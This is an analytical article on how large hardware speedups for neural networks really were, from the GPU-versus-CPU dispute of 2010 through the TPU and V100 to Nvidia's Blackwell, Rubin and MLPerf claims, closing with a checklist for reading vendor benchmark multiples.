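Andy Keane, who ran Nvidia's GPU computing business, answered Intel's paper in a blog post, quoted by De Maesschalck (2010) in *Intel: GPUs are only up to 14 times faster than CPUs*. Keane joked that he had never seen a company announce that a competitor's product was "only" up to 14 times as fast as its own. He conceded that some applications sped up only tenfold, but said hundreds of developers had seen speedups of 100x or more. Computerworld's *Battle lines drawn over parallel processing* reports that he linked to ten such customers and called Intel's paper "bad science". Intel replied that Nvidia had quoted the paper out of context.

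Keane was right that the GPU was old. The bit-tech article *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* dates the GTX 280 to June 2008 and the Core i7-960 to October 2009. If a GTX 480 had improved Intel's convolution result by the two to three times that Cireşan and colleagues saw, the GPU's advantage would have been about 6x to 8x, still less than tenfold.

He also suspected that Intel had run the GPU programs without optimizing them. Lee and colleagues reported that they had optimized them, but Intel did not publish its code, so nobody outside the company could check.

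Keane's best argument was about programming effort. According to CDRinfo's *Intel Claims GPUs Are Only Up To 14 Times Faster Than CPUs*, he cited MIT students who got a speedup of more than 35x from a GPU for the same programming time, and said that tuning code for multi-core CPUs was work for experts. If he was right, Intel's comparison shows what an expert could achieve, but few researchers had an expert to tune their CPU code.

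Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer. Intel sold CPUs and had no fast GPU of its own. In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, mrb points out that Larrabee, Intel's attempt to build one, had been delayed repeatedly. One of Lee's co-authors had also worked on the paper that presented Larrabee. Still, the tuned results for neural-network operations are close to what the two chips' specifications predict, and the blogger's failed reproduction supports the same conclusion. In 2019 the companies had a similar argument with the roles reversed. Nvidia complained that Intel had needed two of its most expensive CPUs to beat a V100, according to The Register's *Bring it on, Chipzilla! Nvidia swipes back at Intel* (2019).

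### How large the jump was

A researcher with ordinary code gained a 10x to 100x speedup by switching from a CPU to a GPU. When the code was well tuned for both, the GPU was about 3x to 5x faster at the operations that matter in neural networks, or perhaps 8x with a newer card. The switch therefore gave a tenfold gain only if we compare programs that took equal effort to write, rather than programs that are equally well tuned.

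The hardware gain looks larger with other chips. In lecture slides, Black-Schaffer compares a quad-core Intel CPU from 2009 with that year's AMD Radeon 5870 GPU. The Radeon's peak was about 26 times as high (2,720 billion FLOP/s against 106 billion), and its peak per watt was 18 times as high. But its memory bandwidth was only 4.8 times as high, so a program had to do about five times as many operations per byte as on the CPU to reach the peak. Black-Schaffer considered Intel's study honest and its result of roughly 3x a more realistic expectation than Nvidia's 100x.

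The larger multiple is in some ways more useful for forecasting AI progress, because researchers in 2009 trained the networks that their actual programs could handle, and for many of them that capacity did rise more than tenfold. But most of the gain was possible because their CPU programs had used so little of the chips' potential. When a CPU program runs at a few percent of the chip's peak, any new platform that makes good performance easier to reach can produce a very large speedup. A new chip can improve much less on carefully tuned GPU software.

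The field as a whole also moved to GPUs gradually. AlexNet came seven years after Steinkraus and colleagues' 2005 experiment and more than five years after the release of CUDA. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro was growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, a 40x gain takes five to eight years, about as long as the field took to adopt GPUs.

Individual groups could move much faster, because the cards were already in mass production. A group needed a graphics card and someone willing to rewrite its program, and could have the whole gain as soon as the new program worked. A newly designed chip must first be manufactured and have software written for it, so its users would probably wait longer for the same gain.

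## Case history: the first chips built for matrix multiplication, 2015–2017

Nvidia had designed its GPUs for graphics, and they happened to suit neural networks. Between 2015 and 2017, Google and Nvidia introduced circuits designed for matrix multiplication. Google reported that its first Tensor Processing Unit, the TPU v1, ran trained networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU and CPU in Google's data centers. Nvidia announced that its V100 had 12 times its predecessor's peak speed for training. Both chips also used numbers with fewer bits, and much of the gain came from that change.

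### Google's reason for building a chip

Google had considered special hardware since 2006, but the few programs that could use it ran almost for free on spare capacity in its data centers. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that it would have to double its data centers to recognize speech with CPUs if people used voice search for three minutes a day. The company decided to build a chip for inference, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had it running in data centers 15 months later.

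The core of the chip is a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each of which multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a sum. With 700 million cycles per second, the peak is

65,536 cells × 2 operations × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second

### How the systolic array works

The grid is a systolic array, a design from the 1970s in which numbers move from cell to cell in a regular rhythm. The chip first loads one weight into each cell. The inputs then enter from the left, one per row, and each row starts one cycle after the row above it. In every cycle, a cell multiplies its weight by the incoming input and adds the sum from the cell above. It then passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

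For example, suppose a 2 × 2 grid holds the weights 2 and 1 in its top cells and 4 and 6 in its bottom cells, and the inputs are 3 and 5.

1. The 3 enters the top left cell, which calculates 3 × 2 = 6 and passes it down.
2. The 3 moves to the top right cell, which calculates 3 × 1 = 3. At the same time, the 5 enters the bottom left cell, which calculates 5 × 4 = 20 and adds the 6 from above. The first result, 26, leaves the grid.
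3. The 5 moves to the bottom right cell, which calculates 5 × 6 = 30 and adds the 3. The second result is 33.

The next pair of inputs can follow one cycle behind, so all the cells stay busy. The full grid sends 256 results to the 32-bit accumulators below it every cycle. The chip processes larger matrices in blocks, and the accumulators add up the partial results. Loading a new block of weights takes 256 cycles, but the chip can do this while still using the previous block.

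The TPU saves energy on memory access by reading each input from its on-chip memory once and using it in 256 cells. In his 2025 talk, Jouppi said this cut the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold.

### What Google left out

The TPU has no caches, no circuits for predicting or reordering instructions, and no way to switch between programs. It has about a dozen instructions, which the host server sends to it, and each typically takes 10 to 20 cycles. Control circuits take up 2% of the die, compared with 30% for computation and 37% for data buffers.

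Google also left out floating-point arithmetic, so the chip could not train networks. It could use 16-bit integers, but it ran at a quarter of its normal speed when both the weights and the inputs had 16 bits. The short schedule ruled out support for sparsity and most energy-saving features. At 10% load, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power.

The chip's main weakness was its memory bandwidth. The chip could read only 34 billion bytes per second from its weight memory, less than the CPU or the GPU that Google compared it with. To reach its peak speed, it had to do about 1,350 multiply-adds for each byte of weights it read.

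### Google's measurements

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centers. Some were MLPs, which are plain, fully connected networks, and others were LSTMs, which process sequences such as speech or text. The rest were convolutional networks (CNNs), which had drawn most of the attention from chip researchers but made up only 5% of Google's inference work. The baselines were an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two dies on an Nvidia K80 card.

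| Network | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to K80 die | Share of TPU's peak achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 41.0x | 16.7x | 13% |
| MLP1 | 18.5x | 60.0x | 11% |
| LSTM0 | 3.5x | 8.0x | 4% |
| LSTM1 | 1.2x | 1.0x | 3% |
| CNN0 | 40.3x | 25.4x | 93% |
| CNN1 | 71.0x | 26.3x | 15% |
| Geometric mean | 14.5x | 13.2x | – |
| Mean weighted by use | 29.2x | 15.3x | – |

The "15 to 30 times" speedup in the paper's abstract is about 15x over the K80 GPU and 29x over the CPU. Memory bandwidth limited the four MLPs and LSTMs on the TPU, and one of them ran no faster than on the K80. The TPU's peak throughput was 33 times the K80's, so on average it delivered less than half of its theoretical advantage.

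The abstract also reports a 30x to 80x advantage in performance per watt, excluding the host server's power. Including that power, the TPU was 14 to 16 times as efficient as the GPU and 17 to 34 times as efficient as the CPU. An operator has to power the servers too, but Google could argue that it would have needed them anyway.

### An older GPU and longer numbers

The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the CPU and GPU results are for floating-point numbers. Jouppi and colleagues had an 8-bit CPU version of only one network because writing it took a lot of work. It ran about 3.5 times as fast as the floating-point version. If all six networks had gained as much, the TPU's speed advantage over the CPU would have fallen from 14.5–29x to 4–8x.

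The K80 had no fast 8-bit mode, and its design was already old. In The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Nvidia's Ian Buck said the company had designed the K80's architecture in 2009 for scientific computing, before researchers began the work that brought deep learning to GPUs. Google chose the K80 because it was widely used in 2015 and protected its memory against errors. Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips did not meet Google's standard for error protection.

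Three other choices affected the comparison with the GPU:

- Google compared single dies, and a K80 card has two. If both dies worked equally well, the TPU's average lead over a whole card was about 7x.
- Google turned off the K80's boost mode, which raises the clock rate, because its servers would have needed more power and cooling. On one LSTM, boost mode made the GPU 1.4 times as fast and used 1.3 times as much power.
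- Every chip had to answer almost all requests within about 7 milliseconds. On MLP0, this limit held the GPU to 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU to 80%. Without the limit, the TPU's lead on that network would have been 7.7x instead of 16.7x.

Google's services had to meet the response limit, so 16.7x is the more relevant figure for them. The lower figure is a better guide for work that can wait, such as processing stored photographs.

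### Nvidia's P40

Nvidia added fast INT8 arithmetic to the P40, a GPU it released in 2016. The P40's INT8 peak was 47 trillion operations per second, about half the TPU's but 17 times the peak of the K80 die as Google had run it. The P40 could do about 12 trillion operations per second in FP32, so INT8 accounted for a factor of about 4 in that gain. The remaining factor of about 4 came from two generations of ordinary progress and a higher clock rate.

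After Google published its results, Nvidia claimed that its P40 was twice as fast as the TPU at inference with a response limit of 10 milliseconds. The Next Platform says that the test used GoogLeNet, an image network, and that the P40 ran 560,000 inferences per second and the TPU 280,000. But in Google's paper, 280,000 is the TPU's result on MLP0, a five-layer network of a different kind. Nvidia's claim therefore seems to combine results from different networks, so the 2x figure is a rough estimate at best.

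Still, the P40 plausibly caught up with the TPU in speed on some of Google's work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU*, Nvidia put the P40's memory bandwidth at ten times the TPU's, and most of Google's networks were memory-bound. The P40 could also train networks. But it was less efficient. It was rated at 250 watts against the TPU's 75, so even if it was twice as fast, it did only 60% as much work per rated watt.

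Jouppi and colleagues had already argued that the TPU was easy to improve too. They estimated that the type of memory used in the K80 would have made the TPU about two to three times as fast for roughly 10 more watts. Google had not used it because it wanted to finish the chip sooner.

### The V100's twelvefold claim

Nvidia announced the V100, a general-purpose GPU with 640 added tensor cores, in 2017, two years after Google began using the TPU. In its white paper, NVIDIA (2017) said that the tensor cores gave the V100 up to 12 times the P100's peak for training and 6 times its peak for inference. The multiples differ because Nvidia compared the V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s with the P100's 10.6 trillion in FP32 for training and its 21.2 trillion in FP16 for inference.

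The twelvefold gain has three parts:

125 / 10.6 = 2 (FP16 instead of FP32) × 1.5 (more and faster units) × 4 (tensor cores) ≈ 12

The 1.5x gain comes from 80 streaming multiprocessors instead of 56 and a slightly higher clock rate. Nvidia made the die a third larger to fit the extra multiprocessors but kept the power rating at 300 watts. When both chips use the same number format, the gain is the 5.9x in the specification records.

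A slide in Larkin's *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (2018) lists the 12x and 6x alongside two much smaller ratios, 1.5x for ordinary FP32 arithmetic and 1.2x for memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's product page described the same step as "over a 5X increase". At launch, The Next Platform's *Nvidia's Tesla Volta GPU Is The Beast Of The Datacenter* estimated an inference gain of only about 3x over the 8-bit integer units in NVIDIA's previous generation.

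FP32 was a reasonable baseline for training because training adds many small products to a running total, and an FP16 total can become too large for the next product to change it. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (Markidis, Chien and colleagues, 2018) explains that tensor cores multiply FP16 numbers but can add the products in FP32, which avoids most of this problem. A developer who had stayed with FP32 on the P100 could therefore move to mostly FP16 arithmetic on the V100, raising their peak throughput twelvefold.

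### Measured gains

Measured speedups for matrix multiplication alone came fairly close to the claim. Markidis and colleagues reached 83 trillion FLOP/s on large matrices, 74% of their card's peak. This was about six times the card's speed in FP32 and three times its speed in FP16 without tensor cores. NVIDIA reported a speedup of more than 9x over FP32 matrix multiplication on the P100.

Whole networks gained much less. Two years after the V100's launch, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained six networks on both chips for *Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (2019). The table uses their results for the largest batches, which generally suit tensor cores best. "Mixed" means the V100 used tensor cores where it could and FP32 elsewhere.

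| Network | V100 over P100, both in FP32 | Mixed over FP32 on the V100 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 1.6x | 2.0x | 3.3x |
| VGG16 (images) | 1.6x | 1.9x | 3.0x |
| Inception V3 (images) | 1.6x | 1.7x | 2.7x |
| Transformer (translation) | 1.6x | 1.1x | 1.7x |
| LSTM (text) | 1.5x | 1.04x | 1.6x |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 1.2x | 1.04x | 1.3x |

The FP32 gains are close to the 1.5x expected from the specifications. Tensor cores should have added another 8x over FP32, but they at most doubled the speed, and the three language and speech networks gained 10% or less from them. Wang and colleagues found that the networks used only 4% to 9% of the tensor cores' peak.

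Other ResNet-50 tests also showed speedups well short of 12x. In *Deep Learning at Scale on NVIDIA V100 Accelerators*, Xu, Han and Ta compared servers with four V100s to servers with four P100s at Dell EMC. With both chips in FP16, the V100s were 2.0 times as fast in one software framework and 2.2 times as fast in another, though their peak speed was 5.9 times as high. The best published result is Nvidia's own. NVIDIA's *Volta Tensor Core GPU Achieves New AI Performance Milestones* reports 1,075 images per second, four times the speed of the previous generation. In a standalone test, the company reached 1,360 images per second, which would be about five times the same older result.

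Inference also gained less than the sixfold increase in peak. NVIDIA measured 3.7x over the P100 on ResNet-50 with a 7-millisecond limit.

### Why real networks gained less

NVIDIA explains part of the shortfall with Amdahl's law. If a new circuit speeds up a fraction f of the running time by a factor s, then

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The V100's tensor cores have eight times its peak FP32 throughput. The twofold gain in ResNet-50 training speed is consistent with tensor cores speeding up 58% of the running time eightfold and leaving the rest unchanged. In that case, even infinitely fast tensor cores would have made training only 2.4 times as fast.

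The rest of the time goes mostly to steps that do little arithmetic. In *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), matrix products account for 99.8% of the operations in training a layer of the language model BERT, but only 61% of the running time. If the matrix products took no time, the layer would train 2.6 times as fast. The speed of the other steps, such as adding two sets of numbers or setting negative values to zero, depends mainly on memory.

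Memory bandwidth rose only from 732 billion bytes per second on the P100 to 900 billion on the V100. To reach the chip's peak speed, a program had to do about 14 operations per byte of memory traffic on the P100 in FP32 and about 140 on the V100's tensor cores. FP16 offsets part of this increase by halving the number of bytes per value, but parts of a mixed-precision run stay in FP32.

Early software also held the V100 back. When Markidis and colleagues wrote a simple program for the tensor cores, it ran no faster than Nvidia's FP32 library. Keeping data in the chip's shared memory made it about five times as fast. In November 2017 the cloud provider Rescale found that V100s trained ResNet-50 more than twice as fast as P100s in one framework, but in another, eight V100s were only 40% faster than eight P100s.

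Better software then nearly doubled the speed of the same eight-GPU Nvidia server within a year, from 4,200 to 7,850 images per second. Nvidia's engineers merged neighboring layers so that intermediate results stayed on the chip, and stored images in the order that tensor cores need, which removed a slow rearranging step. They also moved image decoding from the CPU to the GPUs, because the CPU could no longer supply images fast enough.

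### Two gains collected together

The peak gains of the two chips divide in a similar way. For the TPU, this assumes that INT8 gives the same 4x gain over FP32 as it does on the P40.

| | TPU v1 over a K80 die | V100 over P100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in peak | 33x | 12x |
| From shorter numbers | 4x | 2x |
| From matrix circuits and everything else | 8x | 5.9x |
| Measured gain | 13x to 15x on average, inference | 1.3x to 4x, training |

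Neither chip raised peak throughput tenfold when compared in the same number format. The TPU came closer than the table suggests, because its die was at most 60% as large as the K80's and Google made it with a similar process. Per unit of area, its peak throughput in the same format rose at least 14x. But the TPU's memory could not keep up even with the grid it had, so a larger TPU would have gained little on most of Google's work.

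The steps were so large because Google and Nvidia each combined lower-precision arithmetic with hardware built for matrix multiplication in one product, and the gains multiplied. Developers had mostly been running networks in FP32 on general-purpose arithmetic units, although 8 bits were usually enough for inference and 16 were enough for most of the arithmetic in training. Nearly all of that arithmetic was matrix multiplication, so specialized hardware could speed up most of the work.

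The large multiples also applied to narrower tasks. The first TPU could only run networks already trained on other hardware, and for scientists who needed FP64, the V100's peak was 1.5 times the P100's rather than 12 times. Google gave up some of the TPU's advantage when it added training. Its second TPU could train networks in BF16, but its peak was 45 trillion FLOP/s per chip, half the first TPU's 8-bit peak.

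Once a chip has matrix units, the next generation has less to gain. Google's third-generation TPU had two matrix units per core instead of one, and its peak compute was 2.3 times that of the second generation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it trained networks 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.5-fold increase in memory bandwidth.

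## Benchmarks: vendor multiples compared with measured ones

When Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72 in 2024, it promised that the rack would run very large language models up to 30 times as fast as H100s. Later measurements range from about 3x per GPU in an industry benchmark to 98x in a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of that spread comes from differences in how fast each user receives text in the tests.

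### The footnote to the 30x claim

NVIDIA gives the conditions for the 30x figure in a footnote on its product page. Each user receives a token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 tokens per second, and waits at most 5 seconds for the first one. Prompts are 32,768 tokens long and answers are 1,024. The baseline is a set of eight-GPU H100 servers connected by an InfiniBand network. The footnote doesn't specify the number formats. It includes the words "Projected performance subject to change", so the 30x was an estimate.

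On the same page, Nvidia claims only a 4x gain for training. That comparison is between 4,096 H100 servers and 456 racks, which have almost the same number of GPUs (32,768 and 32,832).

None of the GB200's listed specifications is close to 30 times the H100's. Its peak speed in FP4 is 5 times the H100's in FP8, and its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times as high. In *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, Patel and Nishball (2024) looked for the source of the remaining gain by running the scenario in their own simulator with a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. Their baseline was the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory.

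Nvidia's keynote slide showed a simulated 30x gain for the GB200 over the H200, but it compared the GB200 in FP4 with the H200 in FP8. An H200 cannot calculate in FP4, but it can store weights in 4 bits and convert them as it reads them. When both chips used the same format, the simulated gain fell to about 18x.

The long prompts also put the older chip at a disadvantage. Reading a prompt takes a great deal of arithmetic because the system processes all the prompt's tokens at once. An H200 system that must start answering a 32,768-token prompt within 5 seconds can accept only a few requests at a time, which keeps its throughput low. When Patel and Nishball simulated prompts of 512 tokens and answers of about 2,000, with the same limits on waiting time and speed, the gain was less than 8x.

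Nvidia had also chosen an unfavorable way to split the model across H200s. Its slide used 64-way tensor parallelism, which divides every layer among 64 GPUs and requires them to exchange partial results several times per layer. These exchanges use Nvidia's NVLink inside an eight-GPU server, but beyond eight GPUs they use InfiniBand, which is 18 times slower per GPU than the NVLink in a GB200 rack. In the simulation, raising the H200's speed from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens per second per user required using more than eight GPUs, which reduced throughput per GPU by 23%.

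If the figure of less than 8x also uses the same format on both sides of the comparison, as its place in the argument suggests, the 30x breaks down roughly as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| FP4 against FP8 | 1.7x |
| Long prompts with a 5-second limit | 2.3x or more |
| Two dies per package instead of one | 2x |
| Higher peak per die | 1.3x |
| Linking 72 GPUs, faster memory and everything else | 3.2x or less |

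The factors interact, so removing them in a different order would change their sizes. Software is not one of them because both figures in the claim were projections. The like-for-like gain was under 8x per GPU for ordinary prompts, or under 4x per die.

### How one operating point turns 3x into 30x

A system that generates text works in steps. In each step it reads the model's weights once and produces one token for each of *b* users. If reading the weights takes *W* seconds and each user adds *c* seconds of work, then

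step time = W + b × c

per-user speed v = 1 / (W + b × c)

throughput = b × v = (1 − W × v) / c

Throughput plotted against per-user speed is then a falling straight line. It starts near 1/c, where the system serves many users slowly, and reaches zero at a speed of 1/W, where reading the weights takes all the time. Curves for real systems bend and have sudden drops, but they also end at a top speed.

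Suppose an old system needs 10 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.1 milliseconds per user, and a new system does both three times as fast. The table gives each system's throughput in tokens per second.

| Speed per user, tokens per second | Old system | New system | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 29,000 | 3.2x |
| 50 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 5x |
| 80 | 2,000 | 22,000 | 11x |
| 93 | 700 | 20,700 | 30x |
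| 100 | 0 | 20,000 | unlimited |

At 93 tokens per second per user, the old system can serve only seven or eight users, and the new one more than 220. For any given number of users, the new system is three times as fast. A company that has to deliver 93 tokens per second can therefore serve 30 times as many users with the new hardware. But 3x is the better measure of the gain in total work the chips can do, and training has no per-user speed requirement.

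The benefit of linking more GPUs also depends on the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs GB200 NVL72* compares nearly identical GPUs in groups of 8 and 72. Per GPU, the larger group produced 2.3 times as many tokens at the lowest of three per-user speeds, 3.6 times at the middle one, and 1.1 times at the highest. At high speeds, so few requests are in progress that eight GPUs can handle them, and the additional links go unused.

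The ranking of two systems can even reverse depending on the speed delivered to each user. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a GB300 rack delivers 7.5 times as much output per dollar as B200 servers at 72 tokens per second per user, but at 109 tokens per second the B200 servers are 19% more cost-efficient.

### What MLPerf measured

MLPerf is a set of standard tests from MLCommons. Chip makers and their partners run the tests on their own machines, tune the software themselves and submit the results, which other participants can review. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. The inference tests include an offline mode, in which all requests are available from the start, and a server mode, in which requests arrive over time and must be answered promptly.

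The GB200 rack matched its headline number in MLPerf Inference v5.0 in April 2025. *NVIDIA Blackwell platform sets new performance benchmark in MLPerf Inference v5.0* reports "30x token throughput" for the rack. Nvidia compared the rack, which has 72 GPUs, with a server of eight H200s. The rack had nine times as many GPUs, so the gain per GPU was about 3.3x.

Later rounds showed similar gains per GPU. In Inference v5.1, NVIDIA reported that the GB300 was about 5 times as fast as Hopper (the generation of the H100 and H200) on the language model DeepSeek-R1, although MLCommons had not verified the Hopper result. The GB300 was 45% faster than the GB200 in offline mode and 25% faster in server mode.

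Vera Rubin entered MLPerf in September 2026. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, it had up to 3.7 times the throughput of a GB300 rack. vLLM (2026), a software project for running language models, reports that this result comes from a model that processes images as well as text. Rubin gained much less on DeepSeek-R1, where NVIDIA lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s, or 1.75x per GPU. The difference in system size hardly affects this comparison, since the four linked GB300 racks kept 99% of the single-rack throughput per GPU. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) puts Rubin's lead at 95% rather than 75%. It also reports that AMD had the highest total on DeepSeek-R1, but AMD used a cluster of 512 GPUs, and total throughput depends as much on the size of the cluster as on the chip.

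Training gains have been steadier:

| Comparison | MLPerf Training round | Gain with equal numbers of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 over Hopper | v5.0 (2025) | 2.2x on Llama 3.1 405B |
| GB300 over GB200 | v6.0 (June 2026) | up to 1.6x |
| Rubin over GB300 | v6.1 (November 2026) | up to 2x |

All three figures are Nvidia's own, the last from NVIDIA (2026). Multiplied together, they give at most 7x over three launches. The GB200's 2.2x falls short of the 4x that Nvidia projected for training, though the model and cluster size differed.

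On the day Nvidia published the 2x gain for training, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a gain of more than 10x in throughput per watt on MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of AI agents. The hardware is the same, so the fivefold difference comes from the workload and the unit. Agents carry a growing conversation history from one turn to the next (NVIDIA, 2026), which favors systems with more and faster memory.

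### A measurement that beat the claim

SemiAnalysis runs an open-source benchmark called InferenceX (originally InferenceMAX). It tests many chips across the whole trade-off curve between throughput and speed. Nvidia lends the machines, and its engineers help tune both the old and new ones.

From the results of the benchmark's first version, NVIDIA cites a 15x gain for the GB200 rack over the H200 on DeepSeek-R1. In February 2026, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported that at 116 tokens per second per user, a GB200 rack in FP4 produced up to 98 times as many tokens per GPU as H100s in FP8, and a GB300 rack up to 100 times as many. When the GB300 rack also ran in FP8, it still produced 65 times as many.

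The H100 systems in this test were a solid baseline because they used the main techniques that leading AI companies use to serve large models: separate groups of GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers, experts spread over many GPUs, and multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. Patel, who had criticized the claim in 2024, now concluded with his colleagues that Nvidia had promised too little.

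Their data also show that the lead grows with speed. At 75 tokens per second per user, the GB200's advantage over the H100 was up to 55x. Per dollar, Blackwell's advantage was 9.7x at 40 tokens per second and 65x at 116. If the cost ratio is the same at both speeds, 9.7x per dollar corresponds to about 15x per GPU. Nvidia's 2024 claim was for 20 tokens per second, where the lead is probably smaller still. The claim was also for a larger model and longer prompts, so the test did not reproduce Nvidia's scenario. It did find gains above 30x, at speeds several times higher than the 20 tokens per second in Nvidia's footnote.

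Few customers bought such speeds at the time. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek-R1 delivered about 35 tokens per second, while a fast one reached 167. For the typical provider, moving from Hopper to Blackwell cut costs roughly tenfold. This is a very large gain for a single generation, and it passes the tenfold test if one counts output per dollar on this type of model and allows FP4. The gain combines the effects of shorter numbers, a second die and the 72-GPU link, in a workload where the older servers spent much of their time waiting for data from one another.

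The InferenceX results also include gains that do not match the specifications. The GB300's specifications list the same FP8 speed as the GB200 and 1.5 times its FP4 speed. Patel and colleagues measured gains of up to 1.5x in FP8 but only 1.1x in FP4, and suggest that software for the newer chip was not yet fully tuned.

### Gains from software on the same chips

New chips usually go on sale with immature software. The GB300 first appeared in MLPerf in September 2025. NVIDIA reports that six months later the cloud company Nebius got up to 2.7 times the throughput running DeepSeek-R1 in server mode on the same type of rack. The next MLPerf round brought further software gains of up to 1.6x.

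Costs can fall even faster. NVIDIA reports that software cut the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months, at 100 tokens per second per user. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, turning on multi-token prediction cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 on one Blackwell setup from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. These reductions, about 5.5-fold and 4.4-fold, are larger than the gains from most hardware generations.

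Mature chips gain less from software updates. The H200's results in one common setup did not change in four months because its software was already close to the hardware's limit for that task. A comparison between two chips therefore depends on when each was tested. Testing a new chip at launch against a fully tuned predecessor understates the eventual gain, but using the predecessor's launch results can overstate it, because the new chip may benefit from a year of software work that would also help the old one.

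### Rubin's 10x

In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave published what it called the first measured performance of Vera Rubin. It reported 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the GB200 rack, with both running DeepSeek-R1 at about 150 tokens per second per user.

*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) attributes the 10x figure to CoreWeave's baseline, which used GB200 results from 2025. The paper instead compares Rubin's curve with July 2026 InferenceX results for the GB300, the best chip then on sale.

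| Speed per user, tokens per second | Rubin over 2025 GB200, per megawatt | Rubin over July 2026 GB300, per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 3x | about 2x |
| 150 | about 10x | between 2x and 4x |
| 200 | about 6x | about 4x |
| 300 | – | 5.4x |

The last figure comes from the end of the GB300's curve, where the rack can serve very few users. Only Rubin reaches 350 tokens per second, so no ratio can be calculated at that speed.

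The lead per dollar is smaller because a Rubin GPU costs more to own. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the cost at $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. The GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and about 3 times as much at 200 to 250.

CoreWeave's test conditions also put Rubin at a disadvantage. The rack was an engineering sample with early software, and DeepSeek-R1 is too small and the test prompts were too short to show the value of Rubin's larger memory. In October vLLM reported 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU at equal speed on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's newer test with coding agents. Nvidia helped write that report, and the baseline was again the GB200 rather than the GB300. Still, 7.8x is well above the chip's 3.5x gain in dense FP4 peak and 2.4x gain in memory bandwidth, as would be expected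 from the curve for a comparison made well above the slowest speeds.

### The Groq 3 LPX benchmark

Nvidia sells a different kind of accelerator, the Groq 3 LPX, for users who want the highest speeds. It is a rack of 256 chips that keep a model's weights in on-die memory. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* describes its first outside benchmark, which Nvidia showed at a chip conference in August 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, with a context of 100,000 tokens. That was about four times as fast as the next-fastest public service, which reached 870.

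The conditions differed in the LPX's favor. Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests, one after another, to a private service that handled nothing else. The competing services were public and shared their hardware among customers. On the curve above, the LPX was at its top speed and the others were somewhere in the middle. Nvidia's demonstration reached 10,996 tokens per second on the same model, 3.2 times the independent figure, and its presenter described its speed as self-reported.

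The benchmark measures speed for one user and doesn't test Nvidia's main claim for the product. Nvidia says that Rubin and LPX racks together can deliver up to 35 times the GB200's throughput per megawatt at 400 tokens per second per user, on a model with 2 trillion parameters and a context of 400,000 tokens. A rack has only 128 GB of on-die memory, enough for Gemma but not for a model of that size. Part of the 35x comes from making the comparison at 400 tokens per second. Ibarra and colleagues found that the GB200 could not exceed 250 tokens per second on the much smaller DeepSeek-R1, so at 400 it is probably close to its maximum speed.

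### A procedure for reading a claim

The same checks work for most announcements.

1. Find the unit. If the claim is per rack or per server, divide by the number of chips on each side. Watch for combined units. NVIDIA advertises a 50x gain in "AI factory output" for the GB300 over Hopper, which it gets by multiplying a 10x gain in per-user speed by a 5x gain in throughput per megawatt. By that method, the invented system that was three times as fast in every respect would score 9x.
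2. Write down the number format on each side. If they differ, convert both with the method in the next part.
3. Check whether each peak is dense or sparse, and use the dense figures unless the workload really has zeros in the required pattern.
4. Count the dies. A buyer can use everything in the package, but a gain from a second die costs twice the silicon.
5. Date the baseline and find out how well its owner tuned it. Intel's quarrel with Nvidia in 2010 turned on this point. A recent case is AMD's MI355X, which Patel and colleagues measured at up to 10 times the speed of the MI300X. Only the newer chip had working software for dividing inference among separate groups of GPUs.
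6. Identify the workload: the model, the length of prompts and answers, and the speed per user. Then look for the multiple at two other speeds. If it climbs steeply toward the old system's top speed, use the multiple at low speed to estimate total compute.
7. Find out whether anyone measured the result, who ran the test, and who tuned each side.
8. Divide by the change in price or power. Use the power of the whole installation if possible. SemiAnalysis lists the GB200 at 1,200 watts for the chip alone and 1,870 watts with its share of everything else.

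Steps 2 to 6 give the like-for-like multiple. Step 8 usually makes it smaller, although a more efficient chip can have a larger multiple per watt than per chip.

### Operations × bit width

The US export rules for AI chips need a measure that a maker cannot raise just by switching to a shorter format. They multiply a chip's peak by the number of bits in each operand:

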